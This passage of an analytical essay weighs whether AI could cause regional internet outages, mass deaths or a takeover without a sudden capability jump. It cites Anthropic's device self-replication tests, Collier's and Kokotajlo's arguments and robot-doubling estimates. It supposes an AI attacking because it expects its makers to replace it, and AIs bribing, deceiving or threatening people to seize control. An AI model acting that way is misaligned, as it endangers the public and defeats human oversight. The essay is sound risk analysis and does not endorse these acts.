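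Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who studied Mirai, told Engadget that the break-in used in Anthropic's test was trivial, and that spreading pieces of a model across devices is not full self-replication. He expects AI to automate the adapting of attacks to each kind of device, which people used to do. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees "vendor exaggeration". Anthropic was about to go public, so a reader may reasonably discount its claims about AI's power. But Chris Canal, whose company evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, also expects the danger, though he thinks real concern will start in the summer of 2027 instead of the end of 2026.

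### Hundreds of billions, and when to check

In 2016 Mirai used routers and cameras to attack Sony's PlayStation Network and hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Amazon, PayPal and Twitter became unreachable for many users in America and Europe, and Sony estimated its loss at about $2.7 million. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. NotPetya cost about $10 billion and is usually called the most expensive cyberattack so far. "Hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, which is twenty times the cost of NotPetya.

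A longer failure could make up the difference. The world produces roughly 330 billion dollars of goods and services a day, so an internet failure that cut output by a tenth would cost 33 billion a day, or about 200 billion over six days. The 2024 failure cost far less partly because CrowdStrike had a correction ready within hours. The word "persistent" therefore matters in Amodei's forecast, because the swarm would have to keep returning after people removed it. Anthropic's experiments were too simplified to show that it could.

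*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) dates Amodei's essay to 12 September 2026, so his forecast covers 12 March to 12 September 2027. The forecast will be hard to settle even then, because Amodei wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the Internet, and he would not be proved wrong if none did. Tests in which agents try to spread through well-defended networks while defenders try to remove them would be better evidence. Anthropic's projection that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 can be checked sooner and more easily. *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* (Rai, 2026) reports that in October Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the year's incidents early warning shots but cautioned that AI could not yet cause damage on a much larger scale.

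### Killing millions of people

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told CBS News that he worries less about the internet than about "some industrial disaster" caused by an out-of-control AI. An attacker who got past a chemical plant's safety system, as intruders in Saudi Arabia nearly did in 2017, might cause a disaster like Bhopal. Killing millions would take many such disasters, a very long blackout, or something that spreads from person to person.

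*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats biological and chemical weapons as misuse, in which a person does the harm with AI's help. Gradual progress might be enough to help someone make a known pathogen, because the knowledge already exists and a model only has to help them use it. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks. Making a new pathogen requires discovering what works, and in 2025 Chin knew of no credible claim that AI models had suggested previously unknown routes to biological or chemical weapons.

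Luuk uses a simple model to show why discovery takes time however clever the agent is. The agent tests ideas one at a time. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r are useful. Its chance of picking a useful idea is β + (1 − β)r. If a tenth of the ideas are useful, an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 picks a useful one 19% of the time and a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 does so 91% of the time, so the superintelligent agent progresses 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

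In Luuk's model, intelligence improves the choice of experiments but doesn't shorten them. When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. If the model is right, a superintelligence might finish nine years of laboratory work in one year, but not in a weekend. This ninefold limit depends on the value Luuk chose for the ordinary agent, though, and the model leaves out running many laboratories at once. Luuk accepts that software is an exception because its tests take so little time.

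Mass death might therefore not require a sudden jump if known pathogens are enough. If the plan needs a new weapon, even a sudden jump might not make mass death quick. Extinction is even harder to cause. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in widely scattered places and very different circumstances, so an account of extinction has to explain why none of them survive and adapt.

### Collier's argument about takeover

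A takeover has to succeed against everyone who resists it and then last. In her online reply to Harms, Clara Collier calls it "a two-place function", meaning that no particular IQ makes a system capable of taking over the world, because success also depends on the world the system faces. She expects a huge range of ability in which AIs are better than human experts but still can't take over alone. The outcome within that range depends on how people respond, including people with their own AI systems.

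Collier objects that Yudkowsky, Soares and Harms build the ability to take over into their definition of superintelligence. Whether every misaligned superintelligence would have that ability is a separate question, because many of the tasks involved may depend on something other than intelligence. She doubts, for example, that an AI could engineer a pandemic without experiments (section 3), and she suspects that persuading people and predicting events have similar limits.

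One reply is that people could do the physical work. An AI that earned or stole enough money could hire, bribe, deceive or threaten them, without inventing anything. Karnofsky's millions of copies would make this easier, since each could deal with different people. A second reply is that AI might cross Collier's range of abilities quickly, even if the range is wide. If that takes ten years, people have ten years to respond, but if it takes a month they have hardly any time. So a sudden jump would help an AI take over even if Collier is entirely right.

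As AI improves gradually, people may build better defences, as Buterin expects, or hand over so much control that a takeover requires less ability than before. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not. That forecast assumes no jump either, but a system that could overthrow one government might still fail against all of them.

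### Major and decisive advantages

Kaj Sotala distinguishes two kinds of lead an AI could have in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). Most of Bostrom's argument depends on the first, a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI dominate the world. With the second, a *major strategic advantage*, an AI couldn't dominate the world but could still cause a catastrophe, by which he means ten million deaths or more. A country with a large nuclear arsenal is in a similar position, since it can kill tens of millions of people but can't rule the world.

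Rival laboratories with systems nearly as good as the leader's might stop the leading system from seizing control but not from releasing a pathogen. An AI with a major advantage that still fell short of letting it take control would run a great risk by attacking, because the survivors could destroy it. It might still attack if it expected its makers to replace it soon, or hoped to weaken its opponents enough to win later. People with access to such an AI might also have their own reasons to use it in an attack.

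Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks that even a decisive advantage may not need a sudden jump. His *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which was gradual and spread over many countries. A country whose weapons were thirty years ahead of everyone else's could probably still have defeated the rest. He argues that the size of a lead depends on how much technology changes during it. If an AI take-off is ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead is equivalent to a thirty-year lead then. If it is a hundred times as fast, a lead of under four months is enough.

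In Christiano's slow take-off, the economy would grow about 19% a year, roughly ten times as fast as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution (about 2%). The leader would therefore need to be about three years ahead. No company had such a lead in 2026, when one rival matched Mythos's hacking ability within weeks and open-weight models followed in months. Kokotajlo expects that a leader could lengthen its lead by keeping its research secret while using everything its rivals publish. That seems possible, but theft and departing employees would make the research harder to keep secret.

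The comparison is also imperfect because a thirty-year lead in the nineteenth century meant ships and guns that factories had already built, while a four-month lead in AI is mostly in software and designs. Building weapons from them may take longer than four months. In a later essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, Kokotajlo argued that small forces with modest advantages had conquered large territories before, partly by using local allies. Disease also helped in the Americas, but the cases still support the idea that an AI without factories or soldiers could use other people's.

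### How long an AI would need human industry

An AI might keep some chips running for months after a blackout (section 7), but a lasting takeover would also need spare parts, new chips and new robots. Writers who expect a difficult takeover often stress these supply chains. They think killing people would be easier than automating enough of the economy to do without them. This automation would take years unless the AI could invent something like molecular manufacturing, which might also take years of experiments.

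The opposing view is that an AI could start again with a few remotely controlled robots, which would collect leftover chips and other parts and build more robots. Because it would have no competitors, the AI could make new chips with slow, simple machines that are too expensive for companies to use today.

If the AI starts with two robots, reaching a million takes about 19 doublings. That is nine and a half years if the number doubles every six months and 38 years if it doubles every two years. If half the remaining chips fail every five years, the AI would still have 27% of its chips in the first case but only about 0.5% in the second. The dispute is mostly about this doubling time. Both figures are guesses because no experiment has measured it, and nobody has shown that robots can build robots from scrap at all.

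A superintelligence that appeared overnight in 2026 would still need human workers for years, because the world would have few capable robots. Under gradual progress, companies would build the robots themselves and put AI in charge of factories, mines and power stations to save money. In this one respect, slow progress could make a takeover easier than a sudden jump would.

In the table, "shown" means the thing has happened or a test has demonstrated it. "Argued" means the judgement draws on evidence about something similar. "Speculative" means the judgement depends mainly on assumptions.

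| Harm | Present ability (December 2026) | Continued gradual progress | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional outage | Enough: skilled people have caused one without AI (shown) | Would let less skilled attackers cause one (argued) | Not necessary (shown) |
| Outage of several regions for weeks | Not enough: attackers rarely manage lasting damage (argued) | Could be enough, through fast attacks on many sites (argued) | Would help, but attackers would still have to learn the equipment (speculative) |
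| Loss of much of the internet | Enough for hours (shown), but not for weeks (argued) | Could be enough for weeks if a botnet spreads faster than people remove it (speculative) | Would help, but probably not necessary (speculative) |
| Millions of deaths | Probably not enough (argued) | Could be enough, if people misuse AI to make known pathogens (argued) | Might speed up work on new weapons, which would still need experiments (argued) |
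| Takeover | Not enough (argued) | Could be enough if AI systems cooperate or people hand over control (speculative) | Would make it more likely, but might not be enough without robots and factories (speculative) |
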